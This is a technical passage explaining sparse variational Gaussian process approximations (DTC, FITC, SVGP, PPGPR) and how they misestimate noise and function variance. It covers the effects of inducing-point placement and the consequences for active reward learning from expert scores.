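The first factor comes straight from the prior, so the approximation assumes that once we know $\mathbf{u}$, the scores tell us nothing more about $\mathbf{f}$. The second factor can be any distribution over $m$ numbers. To choose it, we minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to the exact posterior, which is the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Rearranging its definition gives

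$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = \mathcal{F} + \mathrm{KL}, \qquad \mathcal{F} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(\mathbf{y}|\mathbf{f}) + \log p(\mathbf{u}) - \log q(\mathbf{u})\right]$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so raising $\mathcal{F}$ lowers the divergence by the same amount. Since the divergence is never negative, $\mathcal{F}$ is a lower bound on $\log p(\mathbf{y})$. The factor $p(\mathbf{f}|\mathbf{u})$ cancels in $\mathcal{F}$ because it appears in both $q$ and the exact model, which removes the only $n\times n$ matrix that needed inverting.

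The first term of $\mathcal{F}$ is the average log probability of the scores. Given $\mathbf{u}$, the expected squared distance between the score of labelled episode $i$ and its reward is the squared distance between the score and the reward interpolated from $\mathbf{u}$, plus the episode's residual variance $r_i$. So with Gaussian noise, the average log probability of the score is its log probability at the interpolated reward, minus $r_i/2\sigma^2$.

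The subtracted part does not involve $\mathbf{u}$, so it has no effect on the best $q(\mathbf{u})$. That is simply the posterior we would get from Bayes' rule by treating each score as a noisy measurement of the interpolated reward:

$$q^*(\mathbf{u}) \propto p(\mathbf{u})\;\mathcal{N}\left(\mathbf{y}\,|\,K_{fu}K_{uu}^{-1}\mathbf{u},\;\sigma^2 I\right)$$

Substituting it into $\mathcal{F}$ gives the bound:

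$$\mathcal{F} = \log\mathcal{N}\left(\mathbf{y}\,|\,\mathbf{0},\,Q_{ff}+\sigma^2 I\right) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i$$

The first term is DTC's log marginal likelihood. The second is called the trace term because the residual variances are the diagonal of $K_{ff}-Q_{ff}$, where $K_{ff}$ is the kernel matrix of the labelled episodes.

DTC uses the same $q^*(\mathbf{u})$, so for given inducing points and hyperparameters the two methods predict the same scores with the same variances. They differ only in training, where DTC lacks the trace term, which can have a large effect. For example, with ten labels at $x=1$, noise variance 0.1 and one inducing point at $x=0$, each label has a residual variance of 0.632, and the trace term is $10\times0.632/0.2 = 31.6$ nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). Moving the inducing point onto the labels removes the whole penalty. DTC has no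 such penalty, and if the scores average zero, its log likelihood is 0.5 nats higher with the inducing point at $x=0$ than at $x=1$. It keeps rising as the point moves further from the labels, because lower prior variance makes an average of zero more likely.

The bound also reveals the fault that caused DTC to select the same point for labelling repeatedly. With the inducing point at $x=0$, a new label at $x=1$ leaves the function variance there at 0.636 under either method, but it adds 3.2 nats to the trace term. Software can use this increase as a signal to add an inducing point.

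### What training does to the noise variance

Bauer and colleagues compared FITC and the variational bound as training objectives, mostly on a one-dimensional data set of 200 points from Snelson and Ghahramani's work. On a subset of 100 points, the exact Gaussian process learned a noise standard deviation of 0.274. They then searched by hand for the hyperparameters and the number and positions of inducing points that gave the best value of FITC's objective. The best solution had eight inducing points and a noise variance of almost zero, although its predicted curve missed many of the data points. With eight inducing points, the variational bound reproduced the exact predictions almost perfectly.

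FITC can do this because its noise includes each label's residual variance, which is smallest near the inducing points. Training can therefore put inducing points next to scores that happen to lie close to the curve and account for the others with the residual variance. The shared noise variance is then not needed to fit the scores.

Another test started with an inducing point on each of the 100 inputs, which makes both methods exact, and let the optimiser continue from there. The negative log marginal likelihood, for which lower is better, started at 33.89. It stayed there under the variational method, but FITC lowered it to 28.39 and moved some inducing points on top of one another. FITC's objective therefore gave the wrong model a marginal likelihood about 250 times that of the exact one. Coincident inducing points act as a single point, so FITC had in effect discarded some of them. By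 contrast, adding an inducing point anywhere can never make the variational bound worse.

The variational bound errs in the other direction and overestimates the noise. The matrix $Q_{ff}+\sigma^2 I$ has $n-m$ directions in which the only variance is $\sigma^2$, so any real variation of the scores in those directions has to pass as noise. Raising $\sigma^2$ also shrinks the trace term directly. The bias fades as inducing points are added, but a poor start can make it extreme. On simulated robot-arm data with 32 input features, of which four mattered, Bauer and colleagues trained each method on 7,168 cases with 40 inducing points:

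| Fit | Noise standard deviation | Root-mean-square test error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, on 2,048 cases | 0.196 | 0.209 |
| FITC | 0.004 | 0.212 |
| Variational, random start | 1 | 0.979 |
| Variational, hyperparameters held fixed at first | 0.278 | 0.276 |
| Variational, started from the FITC solution | 0.213 | 0.212 |

From a random start, the variational fit found almost no structure and modelled everything as noise. It kept the good solution when it started there, so the optimisation caused the failure, not the bound. Bauer and colleagues recommend the variational bound, with careful initialisation and several restarts. They concede that FITC often does well in practice, because optimisers get stuck or stop before they reach its bad optima.

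These errors matter to anyone who uses the noise variance to decide which episodes to send to the expert. Daniel and colleagues' rule with $\lambda=1.3$ queries an episode when its function variance exceeds 0.69 times the noise variance. With the noise levels in the table, that threshold is 0.027 for the exact process, 0.00001 for FITC and 0.69 after the failed variational fit. The rule would send nearly every episode to the expert with FITC, and hardly any after the failed variational fit.

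### Tighter bounds

Two papers from 2025 found the same way to reduce the noise bias. Titsias, and independently Bui, Ashman and Turner (2025), in *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes*, drop the assumption that the scores say nothing about $\mathbf{f}$ once we know $\mathbf{u}$. They keep the mean of $p(\mathbf{f}|\mathbf{u})$ but let its covariance shrink, with one extra parameter for each label. The best value of each parameter has a closed form, and the trace term becomes

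$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1+\frac{r_i}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The new penalty is never larger than the old one, because $\log(1+a)\le a$, and it takes no more computation. In the example with ten labels at $x=1$ and the inducing point at $x=0$, the penalty falls from 31.6 to 10.0 nats. Most of what remains comes from treating the ten residuals separately, although all ten episodes share one reward. A version in Bui and colleagues' appendix that accounts for the sharing would reduce the penalty to 2.1 nats, but in general it takes as much computation as the exact method.

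How much bias this removes depends on the data. With five inducing points on the same one-dimensional data set, Bui and colleagues found that the learned noise fell from 0.126 to 0.115 and the kernel's variance rose by 23%, from 0.087 to 0.107. The change in kernel variance matters more for unfamiliar episodes, because the function variance far from the labels equals the kernel's variance.

Titsias measured the average log probability of test outcomes on three data sets small enough for an exact fit. With 1,024 inducing points, the new bound closed 37% of the gap to the exact process on one data set and 16% on another. The third had no gap to close. Doubling the number of inducing points under the old bound closed 51% and 17% of the same gaps. The new bound therefore improves predictions without extra computation, but it still needs enough inducing points.

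Neither paper changes the variance formula in practice. For fixed hyperparameters and Gaussian noise, the best $q(\mathbf{u})$ is the same as before. Strictly, the new approximation subtracts a further term from the function variance at a new input, but Titsias leaves it out because computing it takes order $n^3$ operations. Bui and colleagues tested the omission on three small data sets and found no measurable loss, while prediction time on the largest fell from 21 seconds to 0.05. The largest is the 32-feature robot arm data set again, where the test error was 1.00 with or without the term, so the model had learned too little to be a good test of its variances. The other two data sets are better evidence, though their test cases resemble the training cases. Far from the labelled episodes, the omission is harmless because the missing term depends on the covariance between the new episode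 and the labelled ones, which goes to zero.

### SVGP

The closed-form bound has two limitations. Every training step uses all the labels, and the noise has to be Gaussian. Hensman and colleagues removed the first in 2013 by not solving for $q(\mathbf{u})$. Their method, the stochastic variational Gaussian process or SVGP, keeps $q(\mathbf{u})$ as an explicit Gaussian with mean vector $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance matrix $S$, and adjusts both by gradient ascent along with the hyperparameters and the inducing points. The bound before solving for $q(\mathbf{u})$ is

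$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{q(f_i)}\left[\log p(y_i|f_i)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(\mathbf{u})\,\|\,p(\mathbf{u})\right]$$

Here $f_i$ is the reward of labelled episode $i$. The first part is a sum with one term per label, so we can estimate it without bias by drawing a random batch of $b$ labels, adding up their terms and multiplying by $n/b$. A training step takes order $bm^2+m^3$ operations, however many labels there are.

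On smaller data sets, minibatch training can be slower than optimizing the closed-form bound. With 1,000 inducing points and batches of 1,000, one training step takes about $2\times10^9$ operations. A hundred passes over 100,000 labelled steps need 10,000 training steps, or about half an hour at ten billion operations a second. The closed-form bound takes ten seconds for each setting of the hyperparameters, so 100 settings take 17 minutes, and each setting uses the best possible $q(\mathbf{u})$. Minibatches are worthwhile with millions of labels. Titsias, for example, trained on 1.3 million cases in batches of 1,024.

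### Reading the variance term by term

The function variance of an SVGP at an input $x$ is

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_u(x)^\top K_{uu}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_u(x) + \mathbf{k}_u(x)^\top K_{uu}^{-1}\,S\,K_{uu}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_u(x)$$

The first term is the prior variance. The second subtracts $Q(x,x)$, the part of that variance that the inducing points would explain if we knew their rewards exactly. We don't, so the third adds back our uncertainty about those rewards, carried over to $x$. With the ten labels and one inducing point all at $x=0$, the best $S$ is $1/101$ and the terms are as follows.

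| $x$ | Prior | Explained by the inducing point | Uncertainty about the inducing point | Function variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.0036 | 0.636 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.00018 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.9999 |

The subset-of-regressors variance is only the fourth column, while SVGP also includes the other two terms. The second and third terms both contain $\mathbf{k}_u(x)$ twice. Far from every inducing point, $\mathbf{k}_u(x)$ goes to zero, so both terms do too, leaving the prior variance whatever $S$ is. Even if training had stopped far too early, or had wrongly set $S$ to zero, the function variance at $x=3$ would still be 0.9999. SVGP therefore can't suffer variance starvation far from its inducing points, and it needs no inducing points in unlabelled regions to prevent it.

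At an inducing point, by contrast, the first two terms cancel and the variance equals that point's diagonal entry in $S$. If an inducing point has moved outside the labelled region, the variance there therefore depends only on the value training gave that entry, which may be too low. This weakness needs separate treatment.

Replacing the second $x$ in each term with $x'$ gives the covariance between two unlabelled episodes. Dropping the residual covariance $k(x,x')-Q(x,x')$ makes the variance of an average over similar episodes far too small, as happens with FIC.

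### Pass/fail answers and comparisons

The bound includes the average of $\log p(y_i|f_i)$ over a Gaussian for $f_i$. When the expert only marks episodes as pass or fail, this average has no closed form, but it is a one-dimensional integral that a weighted sum over a few well-chosen values of $f_i$ computes accurately. A comparison between two episodes depends only on the difference of their rewards, which is also Gaussian under $q$, so it too requires only a one-dimensional integral. Hensman and colleagues extended SVGP to answers of this kind in 2015. Unlike the Laplace approximation, the method never factors an $n\times n$ matrix.

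Pass/fail answers leave much more uncertainty than numerical scores. Suppose the probability of a pass is a logistic function of the reward, which has prior variance 1. Each answer then adds at most a quarter to the precision (the inverse variance) of the reward, whereas a score with noise variance 0.1 adds ten. Ten numerical scores at $x=0$ reduce the function variance there to 0.010, but ten pass/fail answers can't reduce it below $1/(1+10/4)=0.29$. An answer adds less precision when the predicted probability of a pass is already near 0 or 1. The function variance therefore depends on the expert's answers, unlike with numerical scores, and a learner can't compute exactly how informative a query will be before asking it.

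### One score for a whole episode

Suppose each step has its own reward and the expert scores only the episode's total. Law, Sejdinovic and colleagues (2018) solved the same problem for malaria in *Variational Learning on Aggregate Outputs with Gaussian Processes*. They estimated the incidence in each square kilometre from health authorities' case counts for whole regions. A region corresponds to an episode and a square kilometre to a step.

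Take an episode $e$ with steps $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and score $y_e$, and add up the kernel vectors of its steps, $\bar{\mathbf{k}}_u = \sum_t \mathbf{k}_u(x_t)$. Under $q$, the episode's total reward is Gaussian with mean $M_e = \bar{\mathbf{k}}_u^\top K_{uu}^{-1}\boldsymbol\mu$ and variance

$$V_e = k_{\text{sum}}(e,e) - \bar{\mathbf{k}}_u^\top K_{uu}^{-1}\bar{\mathbf{k}}_u + \bar{\mathbf{k}}_u^\top K_{uu}^{-1}\,S\,K_{uu}^{-1}\bar{\mathbf{k}}_u$$

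The score then contributes one term to the sum in the bound:

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(y_e-M_e)^2+V_e}{2\sigma^2}$$

Law and colleagues derive this for Gaussian labels, but their noise variance grows with the number of items in the sum, which suits totals of separately noisy counts. An expert who watches an episode and gives it one score makes one error, however long the episode is, so a constant $\sigma^2$ is the better model here.

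Minibatches now consist of whole episodes. Each new lengthscale requires recomputing $k_{\text{sum}}(e,e)$. Even with this recomputation, one pass over 200 labelled episodes with 1,000 inducing points takes about 150 million kernel evaluations (50 million within episodes and 100 million between steps and inducing points), about 30 times fewer than the five billion of the exact method.

Making $S$ diagonal saves memory but can give badly wrong variances when each score is a sum over steps. In the earlier episode with two unrelated steps, one score left a function variance of 0.52 for each step but only 0.095 for the total, because the errors in the two steps nearly cancel, with a correlation of −0.91. With an inducing point on each step, a full $S$ reproduces these variances and the correlation. The best diagonal $S$ gives each step a variance of 0.09, nearly six times too small, and makes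 the variance of the total twice too large. A policy learner using the step rewards would then be far too confident about how the credit divides between the steps.

The malaria data covered 957 regions containing about a million squares, with between 13 and 6,667 in each region. Law and colleagues trained on 576 regions and used 576 inducing points, spread evenly over the map so that the variances would not depend too much on where the points lay. The model picked out higher incidence along rivers, a known risk factor, from regional totals alone. But no one had counted cases by the square kilometre, so the fine-scale variances went untested. Law and colleagues warn that a model can do well on regional totals without getting the individual squares right. Similarly, step rewards that have been checked only against episode scores may still be wrong for individual steps.

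Law and colleagues tested the variances on artificial data, where they knew the true rate of every item. Counts can't be negative, so the model has to turn the Gaussian process into a positive rate, and they tried both squaring it and exponentiating it. The two versions predicted about equally well, but only the squared version was well calibrated, meaning that its error bars contained the true rate about as often as they should. They attribute the exponential version's worse calibration to a second lower bound that it needs on top of the first. A model with Gaussian scores doesn't need this second bound.

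### How many inducing points are enough

A small KL divergence says something about the variance at every input, including unlabelled ones. Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020), in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression*, prove that if twice the divergence is at most $\gamma$, and $\gamma$ is at most 0.2, then at any $x$

$$\left|1-\frac{v_{\text{approx}}(x)}{v_{\text{exact}}(x)}\right| < \sqrt{3\gamma}$$

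The predicted score is also within $\sqrt\gamma$ exact standard deviations of the exact prediction. This holds because the divergence between two processes is at least as large as the divergence between their distributions at any single input, and a small divergence between two one-dimensional Gaussians implies that their means and variances are close.

We can't compute the divergence without the exact marginal likelihood, but Burt and colleagues describe an upper bound on that likelihood that takes only order $nm^2$ operations. The difference between the upper and lower bounds limits the divergence. In principle, this certifies the variance at all inputs, including those far from the training data, without needing test labels. But guaranteeing a variance within 10% of the exact one requires a divergence below 0.0017 nats, and the theorem gives no guarantee above 0.1 nats. Software usually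 adds a tiny constant to the diagonal of $K_{uu}$ for numerical stability, and Burt and colleagues report that this alone can separate the bounds by a few nats. We may therefore be unable to certify the variances even when they are good. The certificate also compares the approximation only with an exact process that has the same kernel, and that kernel may be wrong.

The number of inducing points needed to make the divergence small depends on the smoothness of the kernel and the number of features $D$. For the squared exponential kernel and normally distributed inputs, order $(\log n)^D$ points are enough, and with fewer the divergence grows almost in proportion to $n$. Going from 1,000 labels to 100,000 multiplies $(\log n)^D$ by only 1.7 with one feature. With ten features the factor is 165, which exceeds the 100-fold increase in labels, so there is no theoretical saving at these sizes.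 Burt and colleagues point out that fewer points are often enough in practice, because features with very long lengthscales hardly count towards $D$ and inputs often lie near a surface of lower dimension.

Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, need more inducing points. For smoothness 5/2, a common choice, the upper bound on the number needed grows roughly as $n^{1/3}$ with one feature and $n^{3/4}$ with three. With five or more features, the bound no longer guarantees that fewer inducing points than labels will be enough.

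All these counts depend only on the labelled inputs. A million unlabelled episodes of an entirely new kind require no extra inducing points, because the first term of the variance formula already covers them. Labelled episodes that are all unlike one another do require more, because no small set of points can represent them. An active learner that always queries the most unfamiliar episode tends to produce such a labelled set.

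Burt and colleagues propose choosing the inducing points greedily, starting with none and repeatedly adding the labelled input with the largest residual variance. They compared this with other methods on three data sets with between 691 and 14,939 training cases. With the hyperparameters fixed, the greedy rule reached the exact solution with few extra points, while random choice and cluster centres needed many more. Moving the points by gradient ascent worked better when there were very few of them, but this advantage mostly disappeared with more points. When the hyperparameters are also unknown, they alternate between training them and choosing the points afresh.

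The greedy rule suits reward learning in two ways. It places inducing points only on labelled episodes, so none fall in regions without labels. Also, when the expert scores an episode unlike the others, that episode has the largest residual variance and becomes an inducing point at the next selection, which stops the learner from querying the same label again.

The method fails on some data sets. On kin40k, the best lengthscales are so short that the approximation was still far from exact with half as many inducing points as training cases. Too few inducing points also bias training towards smoother functions, which affects the variance away from the labels. If the lengthscale in the ten-label example came out at 1.5 instead of 1, the function variance at $x=2$ would be 0.83 instead of 0.98, and nothing in the formula would indicate the error. For data like these, Burt and colleagues suggest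 iterative methods that work with the full kernel matrix.

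## Overconfidence at inducing points far from the labels

Training determines the function variance of an SVGP at an inducing point. That variance can be far too small when the inducing point is away from the labels, even if training has found the best possible $q(\mathbf{u})$.

### One inducing point, one lengthscale from the labels

Keep the ten labels at $x=0$, with noise variance 0.1, but put the only inducing point at $x=1$. Let $k$ be the kernel value between the two inputs, so that $k^2=e^{-1}=0.368$, and let $u$ be the reward at the inducing point. The interpolated reward at $x=0$ is then $ku$. The average of the ten scores has noise variance $s=0.1/10=0.01$, and the optimal $q(u)$ treats this average as a measurement of $ku$ with no other source of error. Bayes' rule gives $u$ the variance

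$$S=\frac{s}{s+k^2}=\frac{0.01}{0.378}=0.026$$

The exact value is 0.636. Like DTC, the formula omits the error in interpolating from $u$. The variance of this error is the residual variance $1-k^2=0.632$, and replacing $s$ by $s+0.632$ gives the exact value. FITC, which treats the ten interpolation errors as independent, gives 0.166.

In the table, predicted scores are shares of the average label.

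| $x$ | Exact score | Variational score | Exact function variance | Variational function variance | FITC function variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.010 | 0.642 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.601 | 1.605 | 0.636 | 0.026 | 0.166 |
| 2 | 0.134 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.642 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.217 | 0.9999 | 0.982 | 0.985 |

At the labels, the approximation makes the opposite error and overestimates the variance. An episode at $x=0$, a kind the expert has scored ten times, gets 24 times the function variance of one at $x=1$, a kind the expert has never scored. Keeping the scores with the lowest variance would therefore keep the wrong ones. The query rule that Daniel and colleagues used, with its threshold of 0.069, would send more episodes from $x=0$ to the expert and none from $x=1$. The extra labels would worsen the overconfidence at $x=1$, where the variance falls to 0.003 with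 100 labels at $x=0$, while the exact value stays above 0.632.

The predicted score is wrong too. Suppose the average label is 1, one prior standard deviation above the mean. The approximation predicts 1.6 at $x=1$ with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the exact prediction of 0.6 is six standard deviations away. A policy trained on such predictions would move towards $x=1$, and subtracting the uncertainty would hardly slow it. If the inducing point is at $x=2$ instead, the approximation predicts 4.8 there with a variance of 0.35, while the exact prediction is 0.13 with a variance of 0.98. When the inducing point is three lengthscales from the labels, they have almost no influence on it, and its variance is back to 0.99.

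These numbers would be right if the true reward were a multiple of a single bump centred on $x=1$, because its height at $x=0$ would then fix its peak. With one inducing point, every interpolated reward function has that shape. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem that makes this point in general. The predictive variance of an SVGP is the sum of two worst-case errors: the error of the predicted score for functions that the inducing points can represent, and the error of interpolating from the inducing points. The exact variance instead measures the worst-case error of the predicted score for functions from the original kernel.

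At an inducing point, the optimal variance is never too large. Uhrenholt, Charvet and Jensen (2020), in *Probabilistic Selection of Inducing Points in Sparse Gaussian Processes*, write the optimal $S$ through its inverse:

$$S^{-1}=K_{uu}^{-1}+K_{uu}^{-1}K_{uf}\,(\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_{fu}K_{uu}^{-1}$$

The exact posterior has the same form, with $\sigma^2I+K_{ff}-Q_{ff}$ in place of $\sigma^2I$. The residual matrix $K_{ff}-Q_{ff}$ has no negative eigenvalues, so including it cannot lower the variance. With Gaussian noise and fixed hyperparameters, the optimal $S$ therefore matches or understates the exact variance at an inducing point.

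Bui and colleagues' tighter bound does not help, because it leads to the same $q(\mathbf{u})$. Their full variance formula, which includes a term they drop for speed, would lower the variance at the labels from 0.642 to 0.096 but leave the variance at $x=1$ unchanged at 0.026.

A second inducing point at $x=0$ removes the error. The labels then measure the reward at that point without interpolation, and the variance at $x=1$ returns to 0.636. The inducing point at $x=1$ can stay, as it caused the error only when there was no inducing point at the labelled episodes.

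### How inducing points end up away from the labels

Training normally discourages placing inducing points far from the labels, because the trace term penalises it. The problem arises when the inducing points are fixed, start too far away, or are too few.

Galy-Fajou and Opper (2021), in *Adaptive Inducing Points Selection for Gaussian Processes*, describe the most popular way to place inducing points as running k-means++ on the data and using the cluster centres. In ordinary regression every input has a label, so the centres fall among labelled inputs. A reward learner with a million unlabelled episodes and 200 labelled ones might cluster all of them. With 1,000 centres, each centre serves about 1,000 episodes on average. The labelled episodes make up only 0.02% of the pool, and if they come from one early policy and resemble each other, they may have no centre within a lengthscale. Nearly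 all the centres then sit among behaviour the expert has not scored.

Letting the inducing points move afterwards may not fix this overconfidence, because the kernel falls off so quickly that moving a distant point slightly barely changes the fit. Galy-Fajou and Opper warn that optimisation becomes extremely slow when new data arrive far from the existing points. In one of their tests, on a time series that arrived in four batches, a gap in the inputs kept the moving points from converging. Active learning creates such gaps because it deliberately selects unfamiliar episodes for labelling.

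Even well-trained inducing points may leave parts of the labelled region uncovered. Jafrasteh, Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato (2021) note in *Input Dependent Sparse Gaussian Processes* that trained inducing points often lie where the function changes. Labelled episodes with similar scores may then have few inducing points nearby, although the expert's scores there are just as informative.

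With many features, there may simply not be enough points. Wenger and colleagues tested this on artificial data with between 1 and 25 input dimensions. In each case they drew 500 inputs uniformly at random and sampled the outcomes from a Gaussian process with known hyperparameters. They then trained an SVGP with 64 inducing points for 300 passes over the data, adjusting the hyperparameters, the positions of the points and $q(\mathbf{u})$ together. Afterwards, they measured two things:

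- **Distance to the data.** The inducing points ended up closer to the data than random points would have been. But as the dimension rose, the average distance from an inducing point to its nearest data point grew, measured in the lengthscales that the SVGP had learned.
- **Share of function variance.** At the inducing points, function variance made up only a very small part of the predictive variance from four dimensions on. An exact Gaussian process with the true hyperparameters gave it a much larger share.

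The share falls both when $S$ is too small and when the learned noise is too large, so a low share could come from either error or both. Wenger and colleagues conclude that both occur, and that the inflated noise makes up for the missing function variance.

The experiment measured variances only at the inducing points. The harm from the small values depends on how many unlabelled episodes fall near those points. In the one-feature example, an episode one lengthscale beyond the inducing point already has a function variance of 0.642. In 25 dimensions, a new episode will rarely fall close to any of 64 trained inducing points, so the low variances may affect few predictions. Cluster centres are more likely to have episodes nearby, because clustering puts them where unlabelled episodes are most common. The inflated noise, however, affects every decision that compares function variance with noise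 variance.

### Why SVGP assigns variance to noise

Jankowiak, Pleiss and Gardner (2020), in *Parametric Gaussian Process Regressors*, trace the inflated noise to the training objective. With Gaussian noise, each label contributes to the SVGP bound the term

$$\log\mathcal{N}\left(y_i\,|\,m(x_i),\sigma^2\right)-\frac{v(x_i)}{2\sigma^2}$$

The function variance $v(x_i)$ appears only as a penalty, so increasing it never makes a badly predicted score more probable. Increasing the noise variance $\sigma^2$ does, and it also shrinks the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives a best noise variance equal to the average of $(y_i-m(x_i))^2+v(x_i)$ over the labels. This already includes the average function variance at the labelled episodes, and the predictive variance then adds $v$ again.

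Suppose the ten scores in the earlier example, with the inducing point at $x=1$, average zero with a variance of 0.1. If we hold the kernel and the inducing point fixed but learn the noise variance, it rises from 0.1 to 0.80, and $S$ rises from 0.026 to 0.18. Function variance is then 18% of the predictive variance at $x=1$, compared with 86% in the exact process with the true noise.

Jankowiak and colleagues consider the split between the two variances arbitrary when the goal is to predict outcomes, because the prediction depends only on their sum. They propose two objectives that treat the variances more evenly. The milder one, variational FITC, applies minibatch training to the FITC model. With fixed hyperparameters, its best $q(\mathbf{u})$ is the one FITC computes directly, so the variance at $x=1$ in the example is again 0.166.

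Their other method, parametric predictive Gaussian process regression or PPGPR, keeps the formulas for the mean and variance of an SVGP but gives up approximating the posterior. It maximises the log probability of the labels under the predictive distribution itself:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\log\mathcal{N}\left(y_i\,|\,m(x_i),\,\sigma^2+v(x_i)\right)-w\,\mathrm{KL}\left[q(\mathbf{u})\,\|\,p(\mathbf{u})\right]$$

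The weight $w$ controls how strongly the prior constrains $q(\mathbf{u})$. Function variance and noise variance now enter the fit in the same way, so a large function variance can account for scores that the mean predicts badly.

### What training on predictions improves

Jankowiak and colleagues compared six scalable methods on twelve public regression data sets, with roughly ten thousand to over a million cases and 3 to 380 features. The table gives the average rank of three of the methods, where 1 is best. The continuous ranked probability score is better when predictive distributions are both narrow and well calibrated.

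| Method | Log likelihood | Continuous ranked probability score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVGP | 4.33 | 4.21 | 2.92 |
| Variational FITC | 2.20 | 2.90 | 4.35 |
| PPGPR | 1.17 | 1.02 | 2.12 |

PPGPR beat the strongest older method by about 0.35 nats per test case. Its predictive variance was mostly function variance, whereas SVGP's was mostly noise variance. In a separate test on vehicle trip durations in three cities, with features from a neural network, PPGPR was also the best calibrated overall.

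The version in the table uses one set of inducing points for the mean and another for the variance. With a single set, a large variance can reduce the penalty for a poor prediction. On the Slice data set, PPGPR with one set had a better log likelihood than SVGP, but its typical error was nearly six times as large (0.298 against 0.051). Using separate sets reduced PPGPR's error to 0.032.

On most data sets, PPGPR had a better log likelihood than even an exact Gaussian process. Jankowiak and colleagues attribute this partly to noise that varies between inputs, which PPGPR can imitate and the exact model can't. Poorly chosen hyperparameters in the exact model probably contributed too. On kin40k, the exact model had the lowest error of all the methods, 0.084, but its log likelihood corresponds to error bars about four times too wide. This comparison is therefore weak evidence against exact posteriors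 in general.

Such tests can't show whether $S$ is right. One of the weaker methods in the comparison sets $S$ to zero, so that the function variance at every inducing point is exactly zero, yet its log likelihood, averaged over the twelve data sets, was only about 0.05 nats worse than SVGP's. The test cases came from random splits of the same data as the training cases, so few of them can have resembled a new policy's episodes.

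In the one-feature example, PPGPR can be better or worse than SVGP away from the labels. Suppose again that the scores average zero with a variance of 0.1, and hold the kernel, the noise and the inducing point at $x=1$ fixed. With $w=1$ the best variance at $x=1$ is about 0.20, compared with 0.026 for SVGP. With $w=0.05$ it is 0.011. The residual variance keeps the predictive variance at the labels above 0.73, far above the scores' variance of 0.1, so any reduction in $S$ improves the fit, and only the prior term penalises it. Jankowiak and colleagues chose $w$ from values between 0.01 and 1 using validation data, and most data sets favoured small values. In full training the inducing point could move or the kernel variance could shrink, so these figures show only what the objective permits. But they show that good calibration among the labels doesn't prevent overconfidence elsewhere.

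### Calibrated predictions or the exact posterior

Everyone in this debate agrees that an SVGP can have poor variances, but they disagree about what should replace them. Jankowiak and colleagues argue that we should train directly for good predictive distributions, because the exact posterior is only as good as its assumptions, and one of those, equal noise at every input, is often false. They suspect that SVGP's successes come more from the power of kernels than from approximating Bayesian inference.

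Ober, Artemev and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Baselines and Benchmarking Approximate Gaussian Processes*, reply that a method which predicts better than the exact model at the same hyperparameters is therefore an inaccurate approximation. Their example is FITC, which can fit uneven noise only by conflating it with uncertainty about the function. They call it debatable whether this is desirable, because it may correct a fault in the model, but the extra freedom may also cause overfitting or unexpected behaviour in other settings. They ask researchers to report how close each approximation comes to the exact solution, along with the usual test scores.

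For episodes like the labelled ones, PPGPR is the better model if it better predicts the expert's scores on held-out episodes. But even for these episodes, a reward learner often needs to separate the two variances. Suppose the expert is inconsistent about fast episodes and consistent about slow ones. PPGPR can represent the inconsistency as function variance at fast episodes, which describes the next score well. An active learner would then keep sending fast episodes to the expert, although more labels would teach it little about the reward. Jankowiak and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the distinction may matter in some applications.

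No scores are available to calibrate the variance for episodes unlike the labelled ones. Both training objectives are sums over labelled episodes, so the variance elsewhere is a by-product of the kernel, the positions of the inducing points and $S$. PPGPR could happen to give a larger variance than SVGP far from the data, where the function variance returns to the kernel variance. In an illustration with uneven noise, SVGP learned the smaller kernel variance. But nothing in the objective ensures that the larger value is correct.

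Approximating the exact posterior closely constrains the variance at unfamiliar episodes, because the theorem of Burt and colleagues applies at every input, labelled or not. A sufficiently small divergence therefore rules out the error at $x=1$. If the kernel is reasonable, this makes the exact posterior the better target for judging unfamiliar episodes. If the expert's consistency varies, it is safer to give the model a noise variance that depends on the input and then approximate that model's posterior closely. Wenger and colleagues also aim to match the exact posterior, but they use a different approximation, the computation-aware Gaussian process, whose variance is never below the exact one for fixed hyperparameters.

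### Where to put inducing points

The safest choice is to place inducing points only on labelled inputs, using all the distinct ones if there are few enough and otherwise selecting among them with the greedy rule of Burt and colleagues. That rule always picks the input with the largest residual variance, so applying it to the unlabelled pool would select the most unfamiliar episodes first and recreate the overconfidence.

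Some variants of the rule also use the scores. *Joint Parameter and State-Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes one by Moss and colleagues that multiplies the remaining standard deviation at each candidate by a measure of how good its outcome was. This suits a search for the single best input, but a reward model also has to identify bad episodes. The variant may leave those without inducing points, so the plain rule is the better default.

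When labels arrive over time, Galy-Fajou and Opper offer a simpler rule: add a new labelled input as an inducing point if its kernel value with every existing inducing point is below a threshold $\rho$. This takes almost no extra computation, because training needs those kernel values anyway. For a kernel with unit variance, the rule keeps the residual variance of every labelled input at or below $1-\rho^2$. A threshold of 0.95 gives a limit of 0.098, about the noise variance of one label in the running example. Ten labels at the same input share one interpolation error, so the limit for that input should be nearer $0.1/10=0.01$, which requires $\rho=0.995$ and an inducing point within a tenth of a lengthscale. The rule needs rerunning whenever training changes the lengthscale. Galy-Fajou and Opper worry that it will pick outliers, but in reward learning a labelled outlier is often the expert's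 only score for a new kind of behaviour, so it should have an inducing point.

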